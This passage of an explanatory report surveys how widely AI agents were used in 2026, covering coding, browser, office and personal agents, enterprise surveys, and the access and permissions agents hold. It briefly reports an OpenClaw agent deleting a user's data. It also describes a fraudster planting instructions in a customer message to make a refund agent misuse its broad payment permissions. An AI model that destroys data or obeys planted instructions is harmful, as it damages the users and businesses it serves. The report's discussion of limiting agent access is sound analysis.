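This doesn't mean an accountant could replace a software engineer, because people choose their own tasks, and a script that reconciles one set of accounts is probably easier to get right than a change to a bank's payment system. Anthropic couldn't observe whether anyone used the code afterwards. Passing tests is also weaker evidence that the code works when the agent wrote the tests and the user can't read them. Still, people who could not have written a shell command now direct agents that run dozens of them, possibly on a work computer with saved logins.

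### Codex users who aren't developers

OpenAI's agent, Codex, has also spread beyond programmers. OpenAI said that knowledge workers made up about 20% of Codex users in early June 2026, and that their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers. The knowledge workers mainly used it to produce reports, spreadsheets, presentations, contracts and other documents.

Growth rates like this one can mislead, because a faster-growing group can still add fewer people. If 1 million of Codex's 5 million users are knowledge workers and the other 4 million are counted as developers, 10% monthly growth among developers adds 400,000 people, while 30% growth among knowledge workers adds 300,000. Growth rates are even more misleading when a group starts very small, as individual users who aren't developers probably did before their 137-fold growth. A group of 100 people that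 grows 137-fold still has only 13,700.

The way Johnston and colleagues classified users may also have inflated the growth multiples. They labelled each person a developer, a knowledge worker or a personal user based on their most common type of request in the 30 days before 11 June 2026, then traced each group back to August 2025. Anyone who tried Codex in August but had stopped using it by spring had no recent requests to label. If the August totals leave those people out, they are too low and make the growth since then look larger than it was.

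People still use Codex mostly for software work. For individuals, organisations and OpenAI's own staff alike, the most common tasks were engineering operations, writing code, understanding code, checking code and managing applications. OpenAI's staff, who had adopted Codex most fully, used it more broadly, with relatively more research and business work. In other organisations, people in sales, marketing and recruiting often used it to produce documents.

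Engineering operations accounted for the largest share of Codex's output in most job groups. That label could cover anything from tidying a repository to restarting a live server, so the large share shows that agents do much more than write code, but not how much access they have.

### What developers report

Surveys can cover every company's agents, but their results depend on who answers and how the question is worded. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 90% of professional developers used coding agents at work at least weekly in May–July 2026, and 68% used them daily. JetBrains surveyed more than 15,000 developers and weighted the sample to resemble the world's developer population. It counted agents "in one form or another", whether they ran on the developer's machine or in the cloud. JetBrains also sells coding tools, including its own agent.

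A developer can use an agent every week and still write most of their code by hand. *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (JetBrains, 2026) reports that developers in the same survey estimated that agents had written about 47% of their code in full, and that they themselves had written 38% with some AI assistance and 27% alone. These averages add up to 112% because respondents chose ranges and JetBrains used the midpoints. Scaled to 100%, the agents' share is about 42%. Only around 22% of developers said that agents wrote more than 80% of their code.

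Stack Overflow doesn't make a leading coding agent, so its annual survey is a useful check. More than 30,000 people responded in 2026. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 66% of respondents who used AI used coding agents and 63% used chatbots. The figure for agents is well below the JetBrains figure, even though it leaves out people who use no AI. The difference may come partly from who responded. JetBrains counted only professionals, and Our World in Data, which republishes some of the Stack Overflow results, warns that the respondents are not a random sample and that frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey. Together, the two surveys support the claim that most developers who use AI now use agents, but they don't establish a precise percentage.

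Stack Overflow also asked what developers use AI for. 67% generated code in areas they knew well and 61% debugged, but only 20% used AI to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, the live versions that customers use. The 20% is a share of developers and Anthropic's 21% is a share of sessions, so their closeness is probably a coincidence. Some developers in the 20% may only have pasted an error message into a chatbot, which requires no access to the live system. Other developers may not have counted themselves because they think of their agent as a debugging tool, even though it uploads fixes to a repository that publishes them automatically.

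## How common are agents that work in a person's browser, files and accounts?

Agents that work in a person's accounts became mass-market products only in the second half of 2026. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up Meta's Muse in its first six weeks, and since early December anyone who pays OpenAI $20 a month can use a similar agent called Dots. Only a small minority of AI users use such agents so far, and companies have said much more about who can use them than about how much access people give them.

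### How an agent uses a screen

Coding agents mostly type commands, but most websites and office programs are designed for a person using a mouse. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026), a paper on the security of browser agents, describes two ways a model can operate these sites and programs.

One way for an agent to use a browser is to work from text. Suppose Maria asks an agent to move her hotel booking by a day. The harness, which is the program around the model, reads the page's underlying structure and numbers each button, link and text box. It sends the model a list with entries such as "[41] Cancel booking" and "[42] Change dates", and the model outputs "click 42". The harness clicks the button, waits for the next page to load and sends the model a new list.

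The other method gives the model a screenshot, and the model outputs the coordinates of the point to click or the text to type. This works with any program that appears on screen, even if its buttons have no usable labels, but the model has to locate each button precisely. Some agents use both methods.

Small errors add up over a long task. If moving the booking takes 15 steps and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, it finishes without a mistake in only 46% of attempts. At 99% per step, that rises to 86%. This calculation is simplified, since real agents can notice and undo some mistakes, but it helps explain how a modest gain in accuracy per step can turn a demonstration into a usable product.

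Computer-use agents have improved considerably since Anthropic's first such model, which scored 14.9% on OSWorld. *Sidekick* (2026), a study of how people multitask alongside these agents, reports that agents in 2025 scored about 60% on basic tasks. In *OS-Omni* (2026), a November benchmark of 300 long tasks on computers, phones and the web, three frontier models all did better than people on the Linux tasks.

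The same models did much worse on iPhones and Macs, where the best results were 33.5 and 25.6 percentage points below human performance, respectively. Some failures would be expensive in real life. One agent submitted the same bank transfer twice, and a second made five confirmed bookings but duplicated one and left out another.

### Logged-in browsers and connected accounts

When Maria logs in to a website, the site stores a piece of data called a session cookie in her browser. The browser sends the cookie back with every later request, and the site treats any request that carries it as hers. An agent in that browser can therefore do nearly anything she could do on every site where she is logged in, including her email and perhaps her bank, without needing her password. It has this access even if she only asked it to change the night of her hotel booking.

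The cookie usually doesn't limit what an agent can do, though some sites ask for a password or code again before a payment, and the agent's developer can add limits. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, a help page for people moving to another browser, warns them not to share cookie or session files unless they trust the recipient and understand what access the files may give.

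Some website owners object to agents that look like customers. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agent products and their safety features, Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's browser agent did not identify itself as an agent. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that the restaurant-booking service Resy has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents.

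With a connected account, Maria instead logs in to her email provider, which asks whether to give the agent a particular kind of access, such as reading her mail. The provider then issues a token for that access alone. If the model later outputs a request to send a message, the provider refuses it, as with OWASP's read-only login. The limit helps only if Maria chooses a narrow scope, and she can just as easily grant permission to send and delete.

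Muse and Dots combine the two arrangements. Each runs on its own computer in the cloud, and the user decides which accounts to connect. But many websites offer no way to give an agent limited access to an account, so these agents can also log in as the user. Dots can do so through ChatGPT's password manager or 1Password, according to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026). Muse can use a stored password without the model seeing it, which makes the password harder to steal but doesn't limit what the agent can do after logging in.

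### AI browsers

Anthropic at first offered computer use only to developers. In 2025 OpenAI offered similar agents to ordinary subscribers, first Operator and then ChatGPT agent, both of which ran in a browser on OpenAI's computers. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) asked 31 people to try typical tasks with Operator and Manus, a rival agent. The participants were generally impressed but ran into serious difficulties. The agents often couldn't do what people expected, and they didn't recognize their own limits well enough to work effectively with a person.

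AI browsers let an agent work on sites where a person is already logged in. Perplexity launched Comet in July 2025 and OpenAI launched Atlas in October. At first, only paying ChatGPT customers could use the agent in Atlas, Fortune (2025) reported. Anthropic instead made Claude for Chrome, an extension that works inside a person's existing browser sessions (*Building Browser Agents*, 2025).

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that ChatGPT agent stopped for approval before sensitive operations, while Comet worked on its own once the user had started it.

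By spring 2026 most leading AI companies had a browsing agent, though the products varied in quality. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how to recognise such agents by their behaviour, tested Atlas, ChatGPT agent, Claude for Chrome, Comet and Manus, which Meta owned by then. It left out Google's Project Mariner because the beta version couldn't complete the study's tasks.

On 9 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its ChatGPT Atlas browser would stop working a month later. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) describes the closure as a reshuffle, since OpenAI moved the agent features into other products. According to Android Authority, the ChatGPT desktop app gained a fuller browser with a password manager, ChatGPT's Work mode gained a cloud browser, and Chrome users got a ChatGPT side panel. Google and Microsoft are also adding agent features to Chrome and Edge. Counting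 only the users of dedicated AI browsers would therefore miss much of the browsing that agents now do.

### What people asked Comet to do

The best evidence on browser agents comes from Perplexity's own records. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) studied people who used Perplexity's Comet browser on desktop between 9 July and 22 October 2025. It measured how many people took up the browser's agent and how heavily they used it, across millions of Comet users and hundreds of millions of queries. It also classified every agent request from a random sample of 100,000 people who had used the agent.

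Productivity tasks, such as editing documents or managing email, made up 36% of requests. Learning and research accounted for 21%, media for 16% and shopping for 10%. Of all requests, 55% were for personal purposes, 30% for work and 16% for education.

The most common single task was help with course exercises, at 9%. Perplexity had opened Comet to university students worldwide on 3 September, so the start of term probably raised that share.

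Many of the requests required little ability to change anything. After exercises, the most common tasks were summarising research, creating or editing documents, searching for products and searching for research, each at 6–7%. All of these except creating or editing documents mainly involve reading. But account management, which includes logging in and changing settings, made up another 7%. The researchers' list of tasks also includes sending email, booking flights and trading shares.

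Comet in a logged-in browser is at access level 3 even while it summarises an article, as is a coding agent with a saved key to a live system. Stein reviewed this study among others and noted little evidence on how many agents could act as well as read, or on whether anyone had restricted their environments.

People who got Comet on 9 July were twice as likely to use the agent as those who got it on 2 October, when Perplexity opened it to everyone, and they made nine times as many requests on average. The first group had 105 days to make requests and the second had 20, which could explain a fivefold difference if the researchers compared simple totals. The remaining gap suggests that usage figures from a product's first few weeks will exaggerate how much later users rely on it.

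### Office agents

Two desktop products gave office workers agents that can carry out long tasks, as coding agents do for programmers. Anthropic's Cowork works on files in folders the user gives it access to. OpenAI's ChatGPT Work connects to services such as Slack and Google Drive, runs scheduled tasks and can operate desktop software, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026). OpenAI released ChatGPT Work first to Pro, Enterprise and Edu subscribers, and within days to the cheaper Plus plan and the Business plan. It has published only a combined user count for ChatGPT Work and Codex.

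Cowork's use is also hard to isolate. The June 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, classified what people got out of their sessions but pooled Cowork with ordinary chat. The most common results across the two were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). In work-related sessions, the most common were documents and reports (20%), explanations (9%) and email drafts (7%).

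Those figures probably describe chat better than Cowork, because chat almost certainly supplies most of the sessions. The blog post data also suggest this. The median chat or Cowork session that produced a blog post involved 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. The categories also describe what Claude made, which reveals little about what it could access. An "email draft" could be text for the user to copy or a message that an agent wrote inside the user's mailbox.

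Perplexity has published more about Computer, a general-purpose agent that it launched in February 2026. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compares Computer with Search, the company's conversational search product, using a sample of 10,000 pairs of sessions in which the same person gave both products almost the same opening request. Computer worked by itself for an average of 26 minutes per session, compared with 33 seconds for Search. Signs of dissatisfaction in users' next messages were 55% less common with Computer.

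The researchers also estimate that Computer cut the time to complete a task from 269 minutes to 36. They assumed how long an experienced person would take over each action that Computer performed, rather than timing people doing the work, so unnecessary actions would count as time saved. A language model's estimates gave similar results, but in a blog summary of the study, lead author Jeremy Yang advises readers to treat the figures as approximate orders of magnitude.

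The summary also has rare data on how often an agent uses other services. Only 7.9% of Computer sessions called a connected service, although those that did made 15 such calls on average. People mostly used Computer for research and for producing documents, which often requires no access to a person's accounts. The true share may be higher, because the sample contains only requests that someone had also typed into a search product, and few people would ask a search product to reorganise their inbox.

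Computer asked for approval in 24.2% of sessions, three times the share in which it called a connected service, so many of the requests must have been for other actions or for calls that the user rejected. Users rarely intervened once it was running, stopping 3.7% of Computer sessions, compared with 3.4% of the far shorter Search sessions. All of these users had joined within three months of launch, and Yang cautions that later, more typical users may behave differently.

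### Personal agents

Office agents usually start working when someone gives them a task, while personal agents keep working between conversations. Most of what personal agents do depends on access to the user's accounts.

OpenClaw popularised the idea of such agents in early 2026. It is open-source software that people run on their own computers and give access to whatever files and accounts they choose. Anyone can install it, but users have to configure it themselves and deal with any mistakes it makes. Axios reported that an OpenClaw agent deleted data belonging to Summer Yue, a Meta employee, after she gave it access to her email. No company runs OpenClaw for its users, so there are no central logs like Perplexity's to show how many people use it or what they do with it. OpenClaw has also influenced other companies' products. Goldman (2026) described Perplexity's Computer as "OpenClaw-like",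 and Meta modelled Muse on OpenClaw, according to Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent*.

Meta released Muse in the US on 8 September for phones and the web. The basic version is free, and heavier users can pay $20 or $100 a month. It can connect to email, calendars, payment services, health apps, shopping sites and smart-home devices. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that users choose whether it can only read their email or can also send messages. A separate agent called Sentinel checks everything Muse tries to do on the internet and can block an action or refer it to the user. Muse asks before sensitive actions such as sending an email, but can carry out lower-risk tasks the user has already authorised.

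OpenAI launched Dots three weeks later, on 29 September. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, describes them as agents with their own cloud computers. A user can give a Dot a standing assignment, such as watching an internet bill for price rises and looking for a better deal. The Dot can also send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. According to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, OpenAI plans to give Dots their own email addresses so people can copy them into a conversation as they would a colleague.

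Price at first kept most people from using Dots. Personal accounts needed a Pro subscription, which starts at $100 a month, because the agents use so much computing power. OpenAI then began sending tasks to cheaper models. It says GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November, costs about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). On 2 December, OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers worldwide on the $20 Plus plan.

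### Access, set-up and regular use

Many more people could use an agent than have set one up, and some who set one up stop using it. Muse is the only one of these products with published figures for both set-up and daily use.

| Agent | Who can use it | Known set-ups or users | Known regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | Anyone, since October 2025 | Millions of browser users by late October 2025 | Hundreds of millions of queries in 15 weeks, including ordinary ones |
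| ChatGPT Work | Paying ChatGPT subscribers | No separate figure | Included in about 40 million weekly users, with Codex |
| Muse | People in the US and Canada, free of charge | More than 10 million in six weeks | About a quarter of those who set it up use it daily |
| Dots | ChatGPT subscribers, from $20 a month | No public figure | No public figure |

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told financial analysts on 21 October that people had "set up" more than 10 million Muse agents. The headline of Osmonbekov (2026), *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, replaces agents "set up" with people who "used" Muse. The total would include someone who named an agent, chose its avatar and never came back. The figure itself seems sound, since it agrees with an estimate that the market-research firm Sensor Tower published earlier that week.

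Roughly 2.6% of the about 385 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse, and 0.65%, or 2.5 million, were using it daily. That is fast growth for a six-week-old product, though curiosity is strongest in this early period. Weekly use would be a fairer measure of an assistant that works in the background, but Meta has not said how many people use Muse weekly.

Muse's power depends on what each user lets it do. Someone who connects no accounts and asks for restaurant suggestions is using it at level 1, while someone who lets it send email and pay for things is using it at level 3. Meta hasn't published how many users are at each level, but the most common use is shopping. Connecting email and calendars is also popular, according to Сизов (2026), in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, a Ukrainian report on the same call. So a large share of active users have probably given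 Muse access to at least one account that matters to them.

Adding Muse's 10 million users to OpenAI's 40 million gives about 50 million people, under 5% of the more than a billion who use AI. This total is very rough because it double-counts people who use both companies' agents and includes programmers who use Codex only for code. It also leaves out Cowork, Comet and OpenClaw.

Access is spreading faster than any of these counts can measure. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced that Dots are now on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, so an employee can have a personal agent at work without asking for one.

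## How many organisations have let agents into their systems, and what holds the others back?

About 40% of large organisations say they are scaling AI agents, which roughly means that at least one department has taken them past the trial stage. The share among all businesses must be much lower, because only about a fifth of US firms use any kind of AI. Surveys contain little information about what these agents can access, which depends on how each organisation connects them to its systems.

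### Borrowed accounts and separate accounts

Companies control access to their systems through accounts. Each account has a list of permissions, which the software checks whenever someone tries to open or change a record. A company can let an agent act through an employee's account or create a separate account for it.

Suppose an online shop gives an agent to Priya, who handles customers' complaints. If the agent uses Priya's account, it can usually open and change whatever she can. This is quick to set up, since the shop has already decided what Priya may do. But the system's records will show her name beside everything the agent does, which makes it hard to work out later which of them made a mistake. And if Priya becomes a manager and can see staff salaries, the agent can see them too, although its job hasn't changed.

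With a separate account, the agent can have fewer permissions than any employee, and the company can trace its actions or shut it off without locking Priya out. But the account keeps working after Priya leaves unless someone closes it. Blake (2026), in *AI Agents Enterprise Adoption Hits 62%, KPMG Survey*, warns that agents often hold credentials for longer than their task requires. A shared agent can also give people access they shouldn't have. A trainee who isn't allowed to open customers' records may be able to get the same information by asking an agent that can open them.

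The agent also needs a connection to each system, which the shop can provide through a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server. The shop has to decide which tools the server offers, such as "find order" or "cancel order", and which credential it uses. If the server logs in as an administrator, the agent effectively has an administrator's rights when one of the tools runs any database command, but can do far less when the only tool is "find order".

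### The permissions behind one refund

A customer writes to Maria's shop to say that a £40 kettle arrived broken. The agent handles the complaint in five steps:

1. It reads the message.
2. It looks up the order to confirm the purchase.
3. It checks the shop's refund policy.
4. It tells the payment service to return £40 to the customer's card.
5. It writes back to the customer.

For this job, the agent needs to read one message and one order, and to refund £40 once. But the shop can't know in advance who will complain, so the simplest solution is to give the agent standing permissions that cover every possible case. It can then read all messages and orders, including names and addresses, and it holds a key that can refund any recent payment, whether or not anyone has complained. If 20,000 payments averaging £50 are recent enough to refund, the agent can refund £1 million, which is 25,000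 times the amount needed for the kettle.

A fraudster could exploit this by sending a message that contains instructions for the model. The agent could also misread the policy and refund everyone who bought a kettle. The shop can limit the damage by putting a small program between the agent and the payment service that, for example, allows refunds only for orders with an open complaint, up to £2,000 a day. But someone has to write those rules, and a daily limit that is usually high enough will be too low in the week a batch of faulty kettles goes out. There is always a temptation to make permissions too broad, because overly narrow ones cause complaints immediately, while overly broad ones cause no trouble until something goes wrong.

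It is hard to establish how often companies give agents more access than they need. Blake cites a 2026 report by Delinea, which sells access-control software. In it, 99.7% of IT and security leaders said they had a formal policy on what data agents can reach. According to the report, companies often fail to back these policies with technical controls. A written policy alone would not stop the kettle refunds. The 99.7% figure also doesn't show how many permissions agents hold or how many they ever use, which would be a better measure of excess access.

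### Two in five large organisations

The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that the results differed between organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue and smaller ones.

| Use of AI agents | Large, 2025 | Large, 2026 | Smaller, 2025 | Smaller, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling in at least one function | 27% | 40% | 21% | 22% |
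| Piloting or experimenting | 43% | 33% | 37% | 37% |
| No agents | 30% | 27% | 42% | 41% |

Among large organisations, the share scaling up their use of agents rose by 13 percentage points, while the share without agents fell by only 3. Most of the growth therefore seems to have come from companies that were already trying agents out. These shares changed little among smaller organisations.

An organisation counts as "scaling" agents if it does so in just one function, such as IT or human resources, and the share for each function is well below 40%. Across organisations of all sizes, 12% of respondents reported scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. The percentages for all eleven functions add up to 84, and about 29% of respondents work for organisations that are scaling agents somewhere, so those organisations average about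 three functions each. Many employees in those functions may still never use an agent. In the organisations that OpenAI studied, only about a sixth of users had used Codex.

About two in ten respondents said their organisations were scaling coding agents, rising to 31% at large organisations. These shares are probably lower than in the surveys where most developers use such agents every week because many organisations employ few programmers, and because programmers can start using an agent long before management would describe the company as scaling it.

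McKinsey defined agents as AI systems that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. This definition should exclude ordinary chatbots, but respondents had to judge which of their company's tools qualified. They may have differed, for example, on whether to count a research agent that only reads.

### Why KPMG's figure is 62%

Every quarter, KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, surveys leaders of US companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. According to Blake, 62% of those companies were "deploying or developing" agents in the third quarter of 2026, up from 53% in the second. The headline on Blake's article omits "developing". McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025* (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025) also reported 62%, but that was the share of organisations that were at least experimenting with agents.

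The second-quarter figure of 53% is easier to interpret, because KPMG's *AI Quarterly Q2 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026) breaks it down. Of the 204 leaders surveyed, 29% said their companies were scaling agents across multiple functions, 18% that they were orchestrating several agents across workflows, and 6% that they were developing or implementing multi-agent systems. The figure excludes another 35% who were piloting agents and 10% who were exploring the possibility.

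KPMG's 62% and McKinsey's 40% agree fairly well once the surveys are compared on roughly the same basis. KPMG's later date accounts for 9 points of the 22-point gap, since its figure was 53% in the spring, when McKinsey ran its survey. Another 6 points come from companies still developing or implementing multi-agent systems, some of which may have had nothing running. Without them, the comparison is 47% against 40%. A sample of 204 has a margin of error of about 7 points, and KPMG surveyed only US companies, whereas McKinsey's respondents came from 97 countries, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*.

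A less careful choice of words can produce almost any number:

| Survey, spring 2026 | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tinkoff and colleagues, large organisations | Scaling agents in at least one function | 40% |
| KPMG, large US companies | Scaling or orchestrating agents | 47% |
| KPMG, large US companies | The same, plus developing multi-agent systems | 53% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues, large organisations | At least experimenting with agents | 73% |
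| KPMG, large US companies | At least piloting agents | 88% |

KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q2 2026* (2026), a separate survey of 2,145 leaders in 20 countries and territories, implies a still higher figure. When asked whether costs had led their organisations to cut back on agents, only 5% of respondents answered that they had not yet deployed any. Taken literally, that means 95% of organisations with more than $50 million in revenue have agents, but many respondents were presumably thinking of pilots or chatbots.

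KPMG's quarterly changes deserve even less weight than its levels. If the autumn survey was about as large as the spring one, the rise from 53% to 62% could just about be chance. Earlier, KPMG's *Agent Deployment Accelerates as Organizations Build Confidence Through Early Wins* (2025) put deployment at 42% in the third quarter of 2025, and KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026) put it at 26% in the fourth. A sixth of large American companies are unlikely to have switched off their agents that autumn, so the question or the sample probably changed.

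McKinsey sells AI consulting through its QuantumBlack arm, and KPMG sells AI transformation projects through its Velocity platform and has alliances with Google and Anthropic. High adoption figures can make clients worry about falling behind, and long lists of obstacles can persuade them to hire a consultant, so the commercial incentive doesn't push all the results in one direction. The choice of respondents may matter more. KPMG's global survey accepted only leaders with direct knowledge of AI use in their organisation, which excluded companies that have no AI.

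### What official statistics add

Government statisticians have no commercial interest in agents, and they survey ordinary businesses as well as large ones. They mostly ask about AI in general, but any company that runs agents is using AI, so their figures give a rough upper limit on how many companies use agents.

Most US firms don't use AI, which limits how many can have deployed agents. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) estimates from the Census Bureau's business survey that about 18% of firms were using AI in April 2026, most of them in only one to three business functions. TechInformed, reporting on a government working paper that draws on the same survey, gives just over 21% for the second quarter. McKinsey's figure for smaller organisations, 22%, counts only those scaling agents, yet it is higher than both estimates of the share of US firms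 using any AI.

McKinsey's "smaller" organisations include companies with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, while 95% of US firms have fewer than 50 employees. Large employers are more likely to use AI, so weighting firms by workforce raises the estimated share that use it. TechInformed suggests that this helps reconcile the Census figure of 18% with another survey's estimate of 78%, which is weighted this way. But when *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* weights the Census results by workforce, the share rises only to 32%. Weighting thus explains 14 of the 60 percentage points between the two estimates, and most of the rest probably comes from differences in who answered and what the question covered.

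Small changes in wording can affect answers to official surveys too. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), the Census Bureau asked until November 2025 about AI used in "producing goods or services" and now asks about AI used in any business function. A company that uses AI only for its accounts could reasonably answer no to the old question and yes to the new one.

European figures are higher, partly because they tend to leave out the smallest firms. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that about 35% of businesses with at least 10 employees used AI in June 2026, up from about 12% in late 2023. Only 10% of those users described their use as extensive, or about 3.5% of all businesses that size. The ONS asks about types of AI such as large language models and image processing, but has no category for agents. In Germany, the share of firms with at least 10 employees using AI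 rose from 26% in 2025 to 37% in 2026, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026).

An October survey for the European Commission comes closer to measuring what companies let AI do. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports that 42% of small and medium-sized companies used AI or "algorithmic management", which includes software for scheduling staff. Most users called their use limited and experimental, and only 2% of companies fully automated decisions. This suggests that few of these companies had handed over an entire process, though an agent can make many changes without fully automating a decision.

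#### Agents that employees bring themselves

Official business surveys can miss what employees do on their own. The ONS found that 55% of employed people in Great Britain used AI for work or education, while 35% of businesses reported using it. An employee who connects a personal agent to a work mailbox gives it access to the company's systems, even if the person answering the survey doesn't know about it. The UK government acknowledged this limitation in DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*, for which interviewers spoke only to the person responsible for technology at each firm.

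Most unofficial use is probably much simpler than that. In a Census Bureau survey in March 2026, 55% of US workers said they had used AI for at least one of 11 work tasks. The most common were searching for information or technical help (37%), writing communications or instructions (32%) and generating ideas (32%), according to Route Fifty's *AI is already on the job, and Census is keeping count* (2026). A chatbot can do all of these without access to company systems.

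### Costs that companies struggle to see

Many companies with agents are holding back on using more of them because of the cost. In KPMG's global survey, 49% of leaders said their organisations had scaled back, delayed or paused agents when the expected costs began to outweigh the value. Only about 20% of Tinkoff and colleagues' respondents said operating costs had constrained their organisation's use of AI, and about 10% said so of agents. KPMG's question was easier to answer yes to, since a company that postponed one rollout and went ahead with five others would count.

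Agents are expensive because they read, call a tool and read again in a loop. Blake cites a McKinsey estimate that they require 5 to 30 times as much computation as a chatbot query. If a chatbot answer costs 1p, an agent doing the same job would cost between 5p and 30p, and halving the price of computation would only bring that down to between 2.5p and 15p.

Prices have fallen much faster than that. According to Stanford figures that Blake cites, the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens between late 2022 and late 2024. But few companies would trust a model no better than GPT-3.5 with their order system. Michael Chui of McKinsey says that companies' token use has grown faster than the price per token has fallen.

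Companies also find it hard to predict what AI will cost. Only 26% of the leaders in KPMG's US survey said their AI operating costs were fully visible, and Blake reports that about 93% of participants in the autumn survey had exceeded their AI budgets. According to Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026), most organisations would need at least several business days to pause AI use that went over approved cost limits. An engineer can cancel one agent's key in minutes, but must first know which agent is overspending.

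This obstacle doesn't seem to be easing yet, though it slows companies more than it stops them. In McKinsey's survey, 60% of respondents expected their organisations to increase AI investment over the next year. Cheaper models may help. In KPMG's global survey, the share of leaders who named access to cheaper models as a major influence on strategy rose from 15% to 22% in one quarter.

### Will 40% of projects end in cancellation?

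Gartner, a research firm that sells advice to technology buyers, forecasts that companies will cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027, mainly because of unclear value and poor governance. Blake cites this forecast alongside the rise in deployment. The two are compatible, because a company that cancels four of its ten agent projects and expands the other six still counts as scaling agents.

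It is too early to say whether Gartner is right. KPMG's 49% does not confirm it, because it counts organisations, not projects, and most delayed projects may eventually go ahead. If half of all companies each abandoned one project in five, only 10% of projects would be lost. McKinsey's data show no sign of a general retreat, since the share of large organisations without agents fell slightly. But *AI spending in asset management tops $100m as agent adoption stalls* (Randall, 2026) reports that adoption of agents was slowing among asset managers and private equity firms in June, although they planned to spend an average of $103 million each on AI over the following year.

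The part of the forecast about unclear value looks plausible. In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to it, about the same share as a year earlier. In KPMG's global survey, the share of organisations that had reached "established ROI", a clear return on their investment, fell from 8% to 7%. An agent that saves everyone half an hour a day can be popular with staff but hard to justify in a budget, because the company still pays the same salaries.

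### Untidy data and missing skills

In KPMG's survey of leaders at large US companies, the most common problem was data readiness and access, which 58% named as one of the biggest challenges in deploying agents. An agent connected to a customer database through an MCP server may refund the wrong order if the database lists the same customer three times under different addresses. A lack of skills in human oversight, such as knowing when to step in, was named by 43% of leaders, and gaps in technical skills by 37%.

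KPMG also asked leaders about resistance to agents among their employees. Between the first and second quarters, the share citing insufficient training or support fell from 53% to 27%, while the share citing extra workload or complexity rose from 28% to 51%. Reported resistance rose from 5% to 20% over the same period. KPMG describes the 20% as "one in five employees", but it surveyed leaders, so the figure reflects what leaders believe about their staff.

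Smaller businesses often have a different problem, which may be that they see no reason to adopt AI. A builder with 12 employees, for example, may have no order system to connect to an agent. The ONS had previously found that the most common barriers to adopting AI were difficulty identifying a use for it, cost and a lack of expertise. In June 2026, 41% of UK businesses with at least 10 employees reported no barriers. If many firms see no reason to adopt AI, that would help explain why agent use has stalled among the smaller organisations McKinsey studied.

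### Security worries

In KPMG's global survey, 33% of leaders called data security, privacy and risk a "great concern" for their AI strategy, more than for any other factor. The share was the same in both quarters, so the concern isn't easing. But many of the worried companies went ahead anyway. Over the same three months, the share of organisations embedding AI across the business rose from 13% to 22%.

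A security department that bans agents also has to stop employees from connecting their own, which is difficult if staff can log in to company email from a personal device. An approved agent with an account that has limited permissions may be safer than a ban that people ignore.

### Mistakes, and who pays for them

How much unreliable results matter depends on the cost of checking them. Suppose Maria's shop has grown and its agent handles 10,000 refunds a month. If it gets 1% wrong and each mistake costs £50, the shop loses £5,000. An employee who spends two minutes checking each refund would need about 333 hours, which at £20 an hour costs roughly £6,700, so the shop would save money by not checking. At an error rate of 2% it would lose £10,000, and checking would be worthwhile, provided the employee catches most of the errors.

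This calculation treats mistakes as independent, which isn't always true of software. An agent that misreads the refund policy may make the same mistake on every refund, whereas a tired employee might misread it only once. Even so, reliability is probably the obstacle that is easing fastest. Agents have improved greatly at everyday computer tasks since 2024, and the share of leaders in KPMG's global survey who said AI was delivering meaningful value rose from 64% to 76% in a quarter.

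Someone also has to answer for the mistakes that remain. When KPMG asked who was ultimately accountable for business decisions that used AI, 29% of leaders named a particular senior executive and 24% named the chief executive or executive committee. Only 3% said accountability was unclear, but just 35% said it was "very clear" where people should review, correct or override the AI's output. Where that is unclear, an executive can be accountable for refunds that no employee knows to check.

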